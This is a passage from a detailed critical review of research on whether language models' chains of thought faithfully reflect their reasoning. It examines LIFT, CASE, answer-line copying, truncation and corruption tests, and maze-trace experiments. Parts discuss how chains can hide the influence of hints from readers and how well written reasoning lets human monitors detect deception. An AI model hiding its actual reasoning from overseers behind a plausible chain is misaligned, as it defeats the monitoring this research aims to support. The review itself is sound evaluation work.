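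The ablation fits this account. When Swaroop and colleagues removed the loss on the answer, sensitivity reached its highest value for every model and benchmark, and accuracy fell every time. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's sensitivity rose from 1.33 to 3.14 while its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.39. Mistral's sensitivity rose from 1.71 to 2.29, and its accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.24. These accuracies were measured on undisrupted chains, so training on disrupted text had damaged the models' normal reasoning. They present this as a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy, and suggest that applications that need transparency might accept some loss of accuracy. But if the score rose mainly because the chains had become easier to disrupt, the higher score would not show that the reasoning was more transparent.

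The truncation scores in the last column of the table are the best evidence against this suspicion. Truncation only removes text, so a habit of going astray after foreign sentences can't raise these scores directly, and LIFT never trains on truncated chains. The scores still rise in all nine pairings, and on SVAMP they double for both Qwen models. Swaroop and colleagues take this as a sign of a real change in how the models reason. It is better evidence than the other two columns, where the foreign fact stays in the text whether or not the later steps do. But truncation scores would also rise if training had made the models worse at answering without a chain, or less confident in those answers, and the researchers measured accuracy without a chain only for the baseline. They warn that a model trained with LIFT "could appear more faithful than it is", and recommend independent checks in safety-critical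 settings.

### CASE: four losses and a mask

LIFT leaves the question in view when the model answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, try to close off that route. They call reasoning faithful if the question influences the answer only through the chain:

p(a | q, c) = p(a | c)

This is the completeness condition of Jia and colleagues in its strictest form. Training a model to answer from the chain alone from the start could backfire, Wang and colleagues argue, because the model might learn to write chains that merely reveal the answer. They therefore begin with ordinary chains, written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2 and kept only if they reach the correct answer, and add three altered versions of the data. The total loss is the sum of four terms:

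- **Standard examples:** −log p(c | q) − log p(a | q, c). The model learns to write chains like DeepSeek's and to answer correctly after them.
- **Counterfactual chains:** −log p(a′ | q, c′). DeepSeek writes a chain c′ that argues for a wrong answer a′, and the model learns to give that answer.
- **Biased questions:** −log p(a | q′, c). The question now ends with a sentence such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is B", where B is wrong. The chain is the original one, and the model learns to keep the correct answer.
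- **Empty questions:** −log p(a | ∅, c). The question is missing, though multiple-choice options remain, and the model learns to answer from the chain.

Only the first term trains the model to write chains. The other three train it to read them, and they reward answers that agree with whatever chain the model is given. A model that picks the option named at the end of the chain would do about as well on these three terms as one that follows the argument.

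The third term is also narrow, because the chain in those examples comes from the question without the professor. The model therefore learns to ignore a cue that did not affect the reasoning. In normal use, the model would see the cue before writing its chain. The loss does not penalize a chain that argues for the professor's answer or reward one that mentions the professor, and none of the four metrics measures either behavior.

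After training, Wang and colleagues add a mask to attention, the mechanism through which each new token in a transformer draws on earlier tokens. The mask sets attention from answer tokens to question tokens to zero in every layer, but the model can still attend to the question while it generates the chain. For multiple-choice questions, the options stay visible. For true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question, because the model needs some indication of which claim to judge.

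### What the four metrics pick up

Wang and colleagues score the filler test by how often the answer changes and the truncation test by the area over the curve. Their other two metrics come from *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), which introduced an earlier training method called FRODO. The first replaces the chain with a counterfactual one, so it is a corruption test on the whole chain. The second keeps the chain and swaps in a counterfactual question. Both count changed answers, but a low score is better on the second because the answer should follow the chain.

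FRODO trains one model to write reasoning steps and a second to answer from them, and it rewards the second for following counterfactual chains. *Making Reasoning Matter* defines faithfulness as how reliably a model uses its steps to reach a correct answer, which combines dependence on the steps with accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on ARC-Challenge, FRODO raised Llama-3.1-8B's filler score from 0.136 to 0.480 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.470 to 0.074.

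They tested CASE on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks, and also tried the training and the mask separately. Averaged over the 12 pairings, the results are:

| | Untrained | Training only | Mask only | Both (CASE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| Filler | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Truncation | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Counterfactual chain | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
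| Counterfactual question (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Combined score | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The combined score is the geometric mean of the four metrics, with the counterfactual-question score subtracted from 1. CASE has the best combined score in all 12 pairings, on average 37% above the strongest competing method. Most of its advantage over the untrained models comes from the mask. Training alone slightly lowers the combined score and lowers the filler score in 8 of the 12 pairings.

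That pattern makes sense because a model can sensibly rely on the question when its chain is gone and still follow the argument in a counterfactual chain when it conflicts with the question. The first behavior gives the model a low score on the filler test, and CASE trains the second.

The counterfactual-chain test matches the training data almost exactly. Wang and colleagues use the same prompt and DeepSeek model to write counterfactual chains for both, though for different questions. The rise from 0.85 to 0.98 therefore shows that the models learnt the task they were trained on. The counterfactual-question test is less similar to the training. Both hold the chain fixed while the question changes, but training adds a misleading sentence or deletes text instead of substituting a new question. The fall from 0.32 to 0.17 is thus somewhat better evidence that the reader now relies less on the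 question.

The mask raises the filler and truncation scores by construction. When dots replace the chain and the mask hides the question, the model has little information for choosing an answer except the options. A model that guessed at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time. With the mask and no training, the three models' filler scores on ARC-Easy are between 0.56 and 0.69, somewhat below the rate for random guessing, perhaps because the options give hints. Without the mask, untrained Llama scored 0.04.

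The mask-only models have the same weights as the untrained ones and see the same prompt while writing, so they write the same kind of chains, and reading them reveals nothing new about where they came from. The dependence is real in the sense that the mask changes how the model produces its answer. Accuracy also drops by only about one point on average, which is encouraging because it means the model can usually answer without looking back at the question. But the mask could give any model a high filler score, whatever its chains were like.

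Wang and colleagues varied the mask on StrategyQA with a single trained Llama model, which shows how closely the scores follow it:

| Share of question masked | Accuracy (%) | Filler | Truncation | Counterfactual chain | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8 | 0.326 | 0.222 | 0.992 | 0.226 |
| 20% | 72.0 | 0.566 | 0.326 | 0.944 | 0.192 |
| 50% | 74.4 | 0.852 | 0.496 | 0.918 | 0.294 |
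| 80% | 76.6 | 0.930 | 0.679 | 0.834 | 0.480 |
| 100% | 71.4 | 0.950 | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.650 |

The filler score nearly triples while the weights stay the same. The two counterfactual metrics get worse. The last figure is odd because swapping the question changes 65% of the answers even though the mask blocks the answer tokens' direct access to the whole question. Wang and colleagues explain that a model without access to the claim may be unable to determine whether to answer true or false, in which case the metric partly measures uncertainty. Alternatively, the question may still affect the answer through a route that the mask leaves open.

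### What the words don't carry

That route runs through the chain's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a transformer computes for each token in each layer, and later tokens draw on it through attention. Every token in the chain can attend to the question as the model writes, so the hidden state at a word can hold information that the word itself doesn't express.

Suppose the triangle prompt contains the false hint that the sides add up to 32, and the chain ends with "now add the three sides". These words don't include a total, but the hidden state at "sides" may already encode 32 from the hint, and the answer tokens can attend to that state. The mask blocks the direct path from the hint to the answer but leaves open the indirect path through "sides".

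Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. With h for the hidden states at the positions of the chain, they prove that under the mask

p(a | q, h) = p(a | h)

The proof uses h where their definition of faithfulness uses the chain c. They count anything that passes through h as mediated by the chain, but it is as invisible to someone relying on the text as a direct path from the question.

One of their experiments partly measures how much this matters. After the trained model had written its chain, they deleted the question and had the model answer from the chain alone, so the hidden states had to be recomputed without the question. Llama's accuracy was 93.8% on ARC-Easy, against 94.4% with the mask, and 85.6% on ARC-Challenge, against 86.8%. On these benchmarks, the words carry nearly everything the model needs to answer correctly, which is a point in favour of its chains.

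Deletion also fits the definition of faithfulness better than the mask does, because the question then has no hidden route to the answer, but it scores much worse on the four metrics. On ARC-Easy, the filler score is 0.374 with deletion and 0.636 with the mask, the truncation score is 0.066 against 0.281, and a counterfactual question changes 20.2% of answers against 0.2%. A deleted question can't influence anything, so those changed answers must have another cause, such as different options or random sampling, unless the question was restored for the test. Wang and colleagues respond that deletion also alters the prompt, and that the result doesn't make the visible chain a poor explanation. Their response is reasonable, but it also means that the metrics can rank two arrangements in the wrong order.

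### Transfer to other benchmarks

Wang and colleagues' strongest argument against narrow overfitting is that the gains carry over to new data. They trained on ARC-Challenge and tested on OpenBookQA, and trained on StrategyQA and tested on ARC-Easy. Across the three models, CASE averaged a combined score of 0.650, against 0.366 for the untrained models. FRODO and the two other fine-tuning methods they compared did no better than the untrained models.

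But the mask works on any benchmark, with or without training. With the mask, Llama trained on StrategyQA and tested on ARC-Easy scored 0.644 on the filler test and 0.234 on truncation, while untrained Llama scored 0.610 and 0.266. For the distilled DeepSeek model, training raised the filler score from 0.690 to 0.760 and the counterfactual-chain score from 0.910 to 0.968. Measuring how far the trained habits transfer would require the trained models' scores without the mask, which Wang and colleagues don't report for the new benchmarks.

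Wang and colleagues also give two examples, the first of which shows how easily a wrong answer can be mistaken for an unfaithful one. The question asks which change in the Earth's surface is most directly related to the water cycle. The untrained Llama's chain of thought wrongly ties the water cycle to the movement of tectonic plates, and the model picks that option. Wang and colleagues attribute the answer to a shortcut from the question, but it follows from the chain. The second example supports them better. A model trained with a rival method writes that students can tell only the relative age of two fossils, "not the exact age", and then chooses "the exact age of the fossils". The CASE model's chain mentions the environment in which the organisms lived, and its answer matches.

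### When the test is the reward

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its outputs instead of giving it text to imitate, so researchers can use it to train a model directly on a sensitivity test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes dropping a random reasoning step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes. A model could earn this reward by giving a wrong answer whenever a step is missing.

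The paper reports a small trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 GSM8K problems. The average reward was −0.141, against −0.343 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, but the two methods optimize different rewards, so the comparison is hard to interpret. As a safeguard, a second version sets a lower limit of −0.05 on how far the answer probabilities shift when a step is removed. The measure of that shift cannot be negative, so the limit could not have had any effect. The measured shift was 0.0000035. If that is right, removing a step made almost no difference to the trained model's answers.

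Jia and colleagues have better evidence that training can help. They trained models on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy by copying the hint. They then changed the hint's value, either in the prompt or in the reasoning chain, and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model responded increasingly to the prompt. Variants that masked part of the gradient or of the weight update made the chains more transparent and the models more robust to wrong hints. They also improved the scores for sufficiency, completeness and necessity. Robustness to wrong hints is a useful check on the necessity score, because becoming easier to disturb can't by itself help a model solve more problems when the hint is wrong.

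## Dependence on surface tokens such as the stated answer

Three of the four CASE losses reward a model for agreeing with its chain, and the easiest way to agree is to copy the answer stated at the end. Many models already do this to some extent without such training. A problem from GSM8K shows why it matters for the tests. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? A typical chain has three sentences:

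- Janet sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs a day.
- She makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.
- The answer is 18.

The last sentence is an answer line, meaning that it states the answer explicitly inside the chain. A model that skips the sums and copies the 18 behaves like the imagined copying model above. Cutting or editing the answer line can change its answer, and truncation and corruption tests count that change as use of the reasoning. To distinguish this model from one that follows the sums, a tester has to edit the sums and the answer line separately.

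### Removing the answer line

Garcia did this in a series of experiments on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the first, he corrupted one third of a finished solution at a time, by swapping arithmetic operators, such as plus for minus, and raising numbers by one. An edit to the last third therefore usually changes the answer line as well. He then repeated the experiment with the answer line taken out. These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5-3B:

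| Solution given | Unedited | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer line | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Without answer line | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowers accuracy by 0.76 when the answer line is present, but by only 0.04 when it is absent. A tester who saw only the first result might conclude that the model relies on the final steps of the argument, when it relies mostly on the answer line.

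The model gets only 6% of these problems right from the question alone, so it clearly benefits from a solution even without an answer line. Yet in the second row, no third of the solution seems to matter much, presumably because the model can work around a damaged part using the question and the remaining steps. Removing the answer line therefore eliminates a misleadingly high score, but the resulting low score would be just as misleading as a measure of how much the model uses the steps.

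Garcia sometimes gives the sample behind the 0.76 as 300 problems and sometimes as 100. The confidence interval, 0.67 to 0.84, is about as wide as you would expect from 100 problems. The difference between 0.76 and 0.04 is too large for this discrepancy to matter.

A more serious problem is that Garcia usually replaced the answer line with another sentence, which also affected the models' answers. After "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A blander replacement, "The calculation above gives the result.", cut the same model's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions from 0.61 to 0.27, and corrupting the last third then raised accuracy by 0.12. Garcia responds by restricting the analysis to the 76 of 300 problems that the model solved in both formats, where the loss from corrupting the last third falls from 0.97 to 0.11. But these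 are the problems on which the model depended least on the answer line. His tables are also inconsistent about which replacement sentence Qwen 2.5-3B was given.

Other models mostly show the same pattern. For Qwen 2.5-14B, the loss falls from 0.17 to 0.02. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested on competition mathematics, it falls from 0.63 to 0.03, and the middle third becomes the most sensitive part, with a loss of 0.15. Qwen3-8B, an exception, loses no accuracy from any corruption when the answer line is present and loses 0.03 from corrupting the last third when it is absent. Garcia counts this as support for his account, though the loss rises slightly instead of falling.

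Garcia also built 60 problems whose solutions give the relevant quantities early and never restate the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.03, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 0.70. He takes this as further evidence that sensitivity follows the answer text. But the first third of these solutions contains the inputs to the calculation, not its result, so the experiment is better evidence that a model uses the content of the steps when there is no answer to copy.

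How far this undermines earlier results depends on the test. Garcia presents his procedure as a replication of Lanham and colleagues, but they let the model rewrite everything after an inserted mistake, including the answer line. If the final answer changes in their version, the mistake (or chance variation in the rewriting) has affected what the model wrote next, even if the model copies its final answer from the new answer line. The problem is more serious for truncation tests, because every cut removes the answer line, and for corruption tests that keep the later steps but edit the answer line.

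Some intervention tests already leave out the stated answer. For its paraphrase test, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) instructs the rewriting model to stop before the final answer.

### Correct and incorrect reasoning with each kind of answer line

Garcia combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines to compare the influence of the steps with that of the answer line. The table illustrates his design with the Janet's eggs problem and gives the accuracies he measured on GSM8K, with 300 problems per condition for the 3B model and 150 for the 8B model.

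| Steps | Answer line | Following the steps gives | Copying the line gives | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 − 3 + 4 = 17; 17 × 2 = 34 | 18 | 34 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 16 − 3 + 4 = 17; 17 × 2 = 34 | 20 | 34 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A model would do well in the first and third rows if it only followed the steps, or in the first and second if it only copied the stated answer. Both tested models are closer to copying. When the steps were right and the stated answer was wrong, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the stated answer 56% of the time.

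But neither model ignores the steps. For the 8B model, Garcia contrasts an effect of 0.94 from the answer line with an effect of 0.01 from the reasoning. The second figure comes from chains with a correct answer line, where accuracy is close to 1 whatever the steps contain and has no room to improve. When the answer line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 0.31 in the 8B model and by 0.38 in the 3B model. Averaging over both kinds of chain gives a fairer comparison. For the 3B model:

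effect of the answer line = ½ × [(1.00 − 0.40) + (0.95 − 0.02)] ≈ 0.77

effect of the steps = ½ × [(1.00 − 0.95) + (0.40 − 0.02)] ≈ 0.22

The answer line therefore has about 3.5 times the effect of the steps in the 3B model and about 5 times in the 8B model.

Even this may understate how much the models attend to the steps. The wrong reasoning in the table contains a plausible mistake, and its sums are consistent. But Garcia's automatic edits, if he used the same ones here, would turn 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 into something like 17 + 4 + 5 = 10. If a model can detect that such an equation is false, it is reasonable for it to rely on the answer line instead.

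### Wrong answer lines and model size

Garcia ran the condition with correct steps and a wrong answer line on ten instruction-tuned models. The last column shows how often each gave the answer in the wrong line:

| Model | Accuracy, correct line | Accuracy, wrong line | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
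| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Copying nearly disappears in the largest model, Qwen 2.5-32B. Its ability to answer 30% of the problems from the question alone doesn't fully explain this, because it was still right on 93% of the 70 problems it couldn't answer that way. It must have worked out those answers from the steps, despite the wrong line that followed them.

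The rows come from more than one procedure, so the table can't show a precise trend. The 1.00 for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from a version with a more forceful wrong ending, and it counts an answer of −20 as following a line giving 20. If such answers aren't counted, the rate is 0.30, though accuracy is zero either way. On the 100 problems that Garcia also gave to the larger Qwen 2.5 models, the rate was 0.59 at 7B, 0.06 at 14B and 0.01 at 32B. Other factors besides size matter too, since the three 14B models range from 0.06 to 0.48.

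For the removal experiment, he reports the 32B model's results only without an answer line, where it lost at most 0.02 from any corruption. The 14B model also lost very little without the line, so this result alone can't show that the answer line has stopped mattering at 32B. The wrong-line result is better evidence for that.

Where the wrong answer appears also matters. When Garcia moved it from the last sentence to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 2% of cases instead of 59%. In another experiment, models followed wrong answers 39% of the time when they appeared at the end of the chain, 1% in the middle and 5% at the start. The effect also occurs when answers are words rather than numbers. On 150 commonsense questions of this kind, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line 76% of the time. Corrupting the final step, which contained the answer, cut its accuracy from 0.82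 to 0.29, but corrupting the step before it made no difference.

These results come from a single-author preprint on models far smaller than today's leading ones, so they are weak evidence about frontier systems. They are more relevant to LIFT and CASE, which used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, a range in which Garcia found a lot of copying.

### Copying at the end, calculating on the way

In most of these experiments, the model read a solution it had not written. To check whether this mattered, Garcia took 147 correct chains that Qwen 2.5-3B had written and gave each a wrong answer line. The model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, about as often as with supplied solutions.

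The steps may still have been useful when the model wrote them. Garcia also stopped models partway through their own chains and asked for an immediate answer. Of the problems that Qwen 2.5-3B eventually got right, it answered only 3.5% correctly after the first step. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the figure was 4.1%. When he gave the model increasingly long parts of a correct solution, accuracy rose from 0.02 with no steps to 0.27 after two, 0.53 after three, 0.77 after four and 0.99 with the whole solution. Much of that increase comes before most solutions state an answer, so copying can't explain all of it.

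A model can use its steps to work out 18, write "The answer is 18", and then copy the 18 when the tester asks for a final answer. A test that edits only the finished chain mostly measures this copying, even if the chain is faithful.

Garcia discusses several possible reasons for the copying. Models may have learnt to treat a final statement as authoritative, to complete a familiar format, or to give more weight to recent text. In the first case, the model may be reporting the answer of the solution it was given, which is a sensible reading of the task and not a sign of bad reasoning.

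### What this implies about training

Garcia trained no models but compared existing ones that differ in their training. On the same 100 problems, the base version of Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the instruction-tuned version. A model can therefore copy without instruction tuning, and the tuning may even have reduced copying.

The distilled DeepSeek model followed the wrong line 98% of the time, even though it was fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning from a much larger model, which might have taught it to rely on the steps. Garcia mostly compares this with the rate of 1.00 for Qwen 2.5-7B and finds no sign that distillation helped. On matching problems, though, the instruction-tuned Qwen's rate was 0.59. The distilled model was also built from Qwen 2.5-Math-7B, which Garcia didn't test, so we can't tell from this comparison whether or how distillation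 changed the rate.

The experiments show that related models of the same size, with different training, can differ by 39 percentage points in how often they copy a wrong answer line. So fine-tuning can probably raise or lower this rate, but no experiment here tests whether training for faithfulness raises it.

Training might well increase copying, however. If every training example ends with an answer line and then the same answer, copying is a simple way for the model to reduce its loss, and CASE's counterfactual chains make copying even more useful. Suppose such training raised a model's copying rate from 0.59 to 0.98. A corruption test that altered the answer line would then change the model's answer roughly 39 percentage points more often, even if the model used the earlier steps as before. None of the LIFT or CASE scores described above separates the answer line from the rest of the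 chain, so they can't rule this out. Garcia recommends that testers measure question-only accuracy, record where chains state the answer, and corrupt every part of the chain.

### Does reasoning stop mattering near the end?

Garcia's first experiment seems to show that the end of a chain matters most. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye and colleagues report nearly the opposite. They argue that chains have a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85% of the way through, after which steps contribute little or even do harm, and they suggest that one could cut those steps.

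They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and measure how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls. The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. The model's margin is

LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

where S is the typical spread of that model's logits, which makes different models easier to compare. The score for a corrupted step is the percentage of this margin that is lost:

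NLDD = 100 × (LD after the clean chain − LD after the corrupted chain) / |LD after the clean chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 5, the score is −25, meaning that the corrupted chain made the model more confident in the right answer. The horizon is the step with the highest average score, leaving out the first step. Ye and colleagues report these positions:

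| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Dyck-n (matching brackets) | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine positions lie between 70 and 85%. In two others, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to cut. The paper's text places the GSM8K horizon at step 5 of 6, but its table lists a total of 8 steps. Because the horizon is defined as a maximum, every set of scores has one, whether or not the model stops using its reasoning there.

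Ye and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment without stated answers, and a model that merely copies the stated answer could produce a similar peak. If the tester changes the first sum in Janet's chain to 16 − 3 − 4 = 11 and deletes everything after it, the model has no total to copy and may or may not recover. If the tester instead changes the second sum to 9 × 2 = 20 and deletes the answer line, a copying model will confidently answer 20. If the chain goes on to restate the total, corrupting that later sentence does less damage because the correct 18 still appears earlier. The score would then peak at the step that first states the answer, even if the model had ignored everything before it.

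They acknowledge part of this problem in their limitations, writing that a low score at a late step may mean only that the earlier steps were already sufficient. The late steps would then be redundant, which may be useful to know for shortening chains, but it would not show that faithfulness decays along the chain.

Copying is a less natural explanation for the bracket task, where the steps track how many brackets are open and don't state the answer. But the average scores on this task are below 13, so corrupting a step made little difference anywhere in the chain.

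Surface tokens may also have affected results on the logic task, where Gemma's average score is −52.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that the chain distracts the model from an answer it has already computed. But in their example edit, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus". If the correct answer is "False", as it is in their sample problem, the word "No" could make that answer more likely without the model reasoning from the edited statement.

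Some separate evidence suggests that late steps can have little or no effect on the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), corrupting the step at which the model appears to commit to its answer changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for a neighbouring or random step. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the result mostly suggests that a single step rarely matters much. The horizon has not been tested against the answer-line control, and its reported position varies too much to treat it as a general property of chains of thought.

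### Training on traces from the wrong problem

If a stated answer can outweigh the argument before it, a chain of reasoning might be useful even when its argument makes no sense. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, a model writes a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm that records which squares it has considered and how far each is from the start. A program can check every line of such a trace, which isn't possible with ordinary English reasoning.

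They compared three kinds of training data. The first had only mazes and solutions. The second added the correct trace for each maze. In the third, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the trace of a different one, followed by the correct path for the original maze. Later, they repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on traces written in English. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved:

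| Training data | Mazes like those in training | Depth-first mazes | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From scratch* | | | |
| No traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| *Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B* | | | |
| No traces | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Traces from other mazes | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

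The small models trained on irrelevant traces did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and far better than those trained without traces. None of the traces they wrote was valid for the maze they were solving. In a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes, the model trained on irrelevant traces solved 89.1% of its mazes, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. Intermediate tokens can therefore improve a model's answers without describing how to reach them. Valmeekam and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to further train the cave model that had learned from correct traces. The share of mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

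They consider the Qwen3-8B results largely consistent with this, because training on irrelevant traces still greatly improved the model. But training on solutions alone improved it just as much. Compared with solutions alone, irrelevant traces did worse on four of the five test sets, and correct traces did better on four of the five, including by 21 points on depth-first mazes. So the content of the traces did make a difference for this pretrained model, which is much closer to the models that LIFT and CASE train.

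*State over Tokens* (2025) makes a distinction that helps in thinking about the small models. Reasoning tokens carry information from one step of the model's computation to the next, and reasoning text is those same tokens as a person would read them in English. The information the tokens carry can differ from what a person reads in them, as when a trace describes the wrong maze. In an answer line the two match, because the model and a human reader both treat the 18 as the answer.

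Valmeekam and colleagues didn't edit the traces while a model was solving a maze, so it's unclear how much the model's path depends on the trace it wrote. The irrelevant traces may have helped mainly during training, or they may give the model extra computation before it answers. Either way, a model that has only ever produced a path after a long trace would probably do badly if a tester cut the trace short, and so would get a high truncation score even though the trace was about a different maze.

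## When training changes what the model knows without reasoning, and how confident it is

Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a language model worse at answering without its reasoning, though less drastically than in the maze models. Truncation and filler scores depend heavily on what the model can work out from the question alone. A change in that ability therefore changes the scores, even if the model still turns a finished chain into an answer as it did before.

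### Forgetting answers

Take a test with four options per question and a model whose full chains always lead it to the right answer. The model also knows 70% of the answers directly. On the other 30%, it guesses at random if it has no chain. When a tester deletes the whole chain, the model keeps its answer on the questions it knows and, by luck, on a quarter of the rest:

answers unchanged = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.775

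So the answer changes in 22.5% of cases. Now suppose that training cuts the model's direct knowledge to 40% of the questions:

answers unchanged = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55

The answer now changes in 45% of cases, twice as often as before, even though the model writes the same chains and gives the same answers after them. The change rate in this example is 1 minus the question-only accuracy, which fell from 77.5% to 55%.

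Removing only part of the chain has much the same effect. If each chain has four steps and only the last one determines the answer, the area over the truncation curve rises from 0.20 to 0.39. Conversely, a model that memorised more answers would score lower even if it used its finished chains in the same way.

The truncation score would also rise if the model forgot no facts but got worse at answering straight after a question. This may happen if every training example contains a long chain, because the model then gets no practice at answering without one.

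### But the model really does need its chain more

One could reply that the test is working as intended. Truncation measures how much the model depends on its chain, and the model now needs its chain on 60% of the questions, up from 30%.

This is right about necessity, which is somewhat useful because a model that can't do a task without writing out its reasoning has to give a human monitor something to read. A commenter on *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the 2023 post that announced the original tests, argues that deceiving people may take more reasoning steps than simply doing the task. If so, when a task is hard enough that the model needs written reasoning, a plan to deceive would probably show up there too.

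But in the example, the chain describes the process behind the model's answers no better than it did before training. Its wording is the same, and the model uses a finished chain in the same way. Training changed only what the model would have done without the chain. If a chain hid the influence of a hint before training, it still hides it.

A different model might have ignored its chain and answered from memory whenever it could. If that model forgot some answers and began to rely on the chain, the same text would describe more accurately how it reached them. Its reasoning would be more faithful, though the model would have lost knowledge. The truncation score would rise from 22.5% to 45% for both models, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

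### A ceiling set by accuracy

When a question has only one correct answer, a model can give different answers with and without its chain only if at least one of them is wrong. This limits the score:

share of answers changed ≤ error rate without the chain + error rate with the chain

On ARC Easy, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested was 96% accurate both with and without a chain of thought. The chain could therefore change at most 8% of its answers, the sum of the two 4% error rates, however much the model relied on it. On the algebra benchmark AQuA, accuracy was 28% without a chain and 43% with one, so the error rates add up to more than 100% and the limit has no effect. Some of the difference between the two benchmarks' sensitivity scores was therefore due to these accuracies.

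One author raised this problem in a comment in the same discussion, pointing out that each task has only one correct answer, so a metric that requires the model to make mistakes before it can show faithfulness "is going to struggle". The author also disagrees with the post's own claim that faithfulness falls as models grow, and instead reads the experiments as finding less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models, partly for predictable reasons related to the metric's design.

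Another author, possibly the same one, replied that people will keep giving models tasks near the limit of their abilities, where they still need to reason. That fits the formula, because harder questions raise the ceiling as well as both error rates.

Accuracy also confounds checks of the measures against human judgement. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested the measures on chains that human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Each measure's score was the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful chain above a random faithful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A rule that labelled a chain unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric. A language model acting as judge scored 0.782. Among chains with wrong answers, which included 69% of the unfaithful ones,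 no metric did detectably better than chance.

These annotators found most of the unfaithfulness where the answers were wrong. In the 2023 results, the two benchmarks with the most wrong answers had the highest sensitivity, which is usually taken as evidence of faithfulness. The two findings are not equivalent, since the first compares chains and the second compares benchmarks, and annotators may be quicker to call a chain unfaithful if it reaches a wrong answer. Still, a rise in sensitivity deserves suspicion when accuracy falls at the same time, as happened with Mistral-7B on GSM8K after LIFT training.

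### Favourite letters

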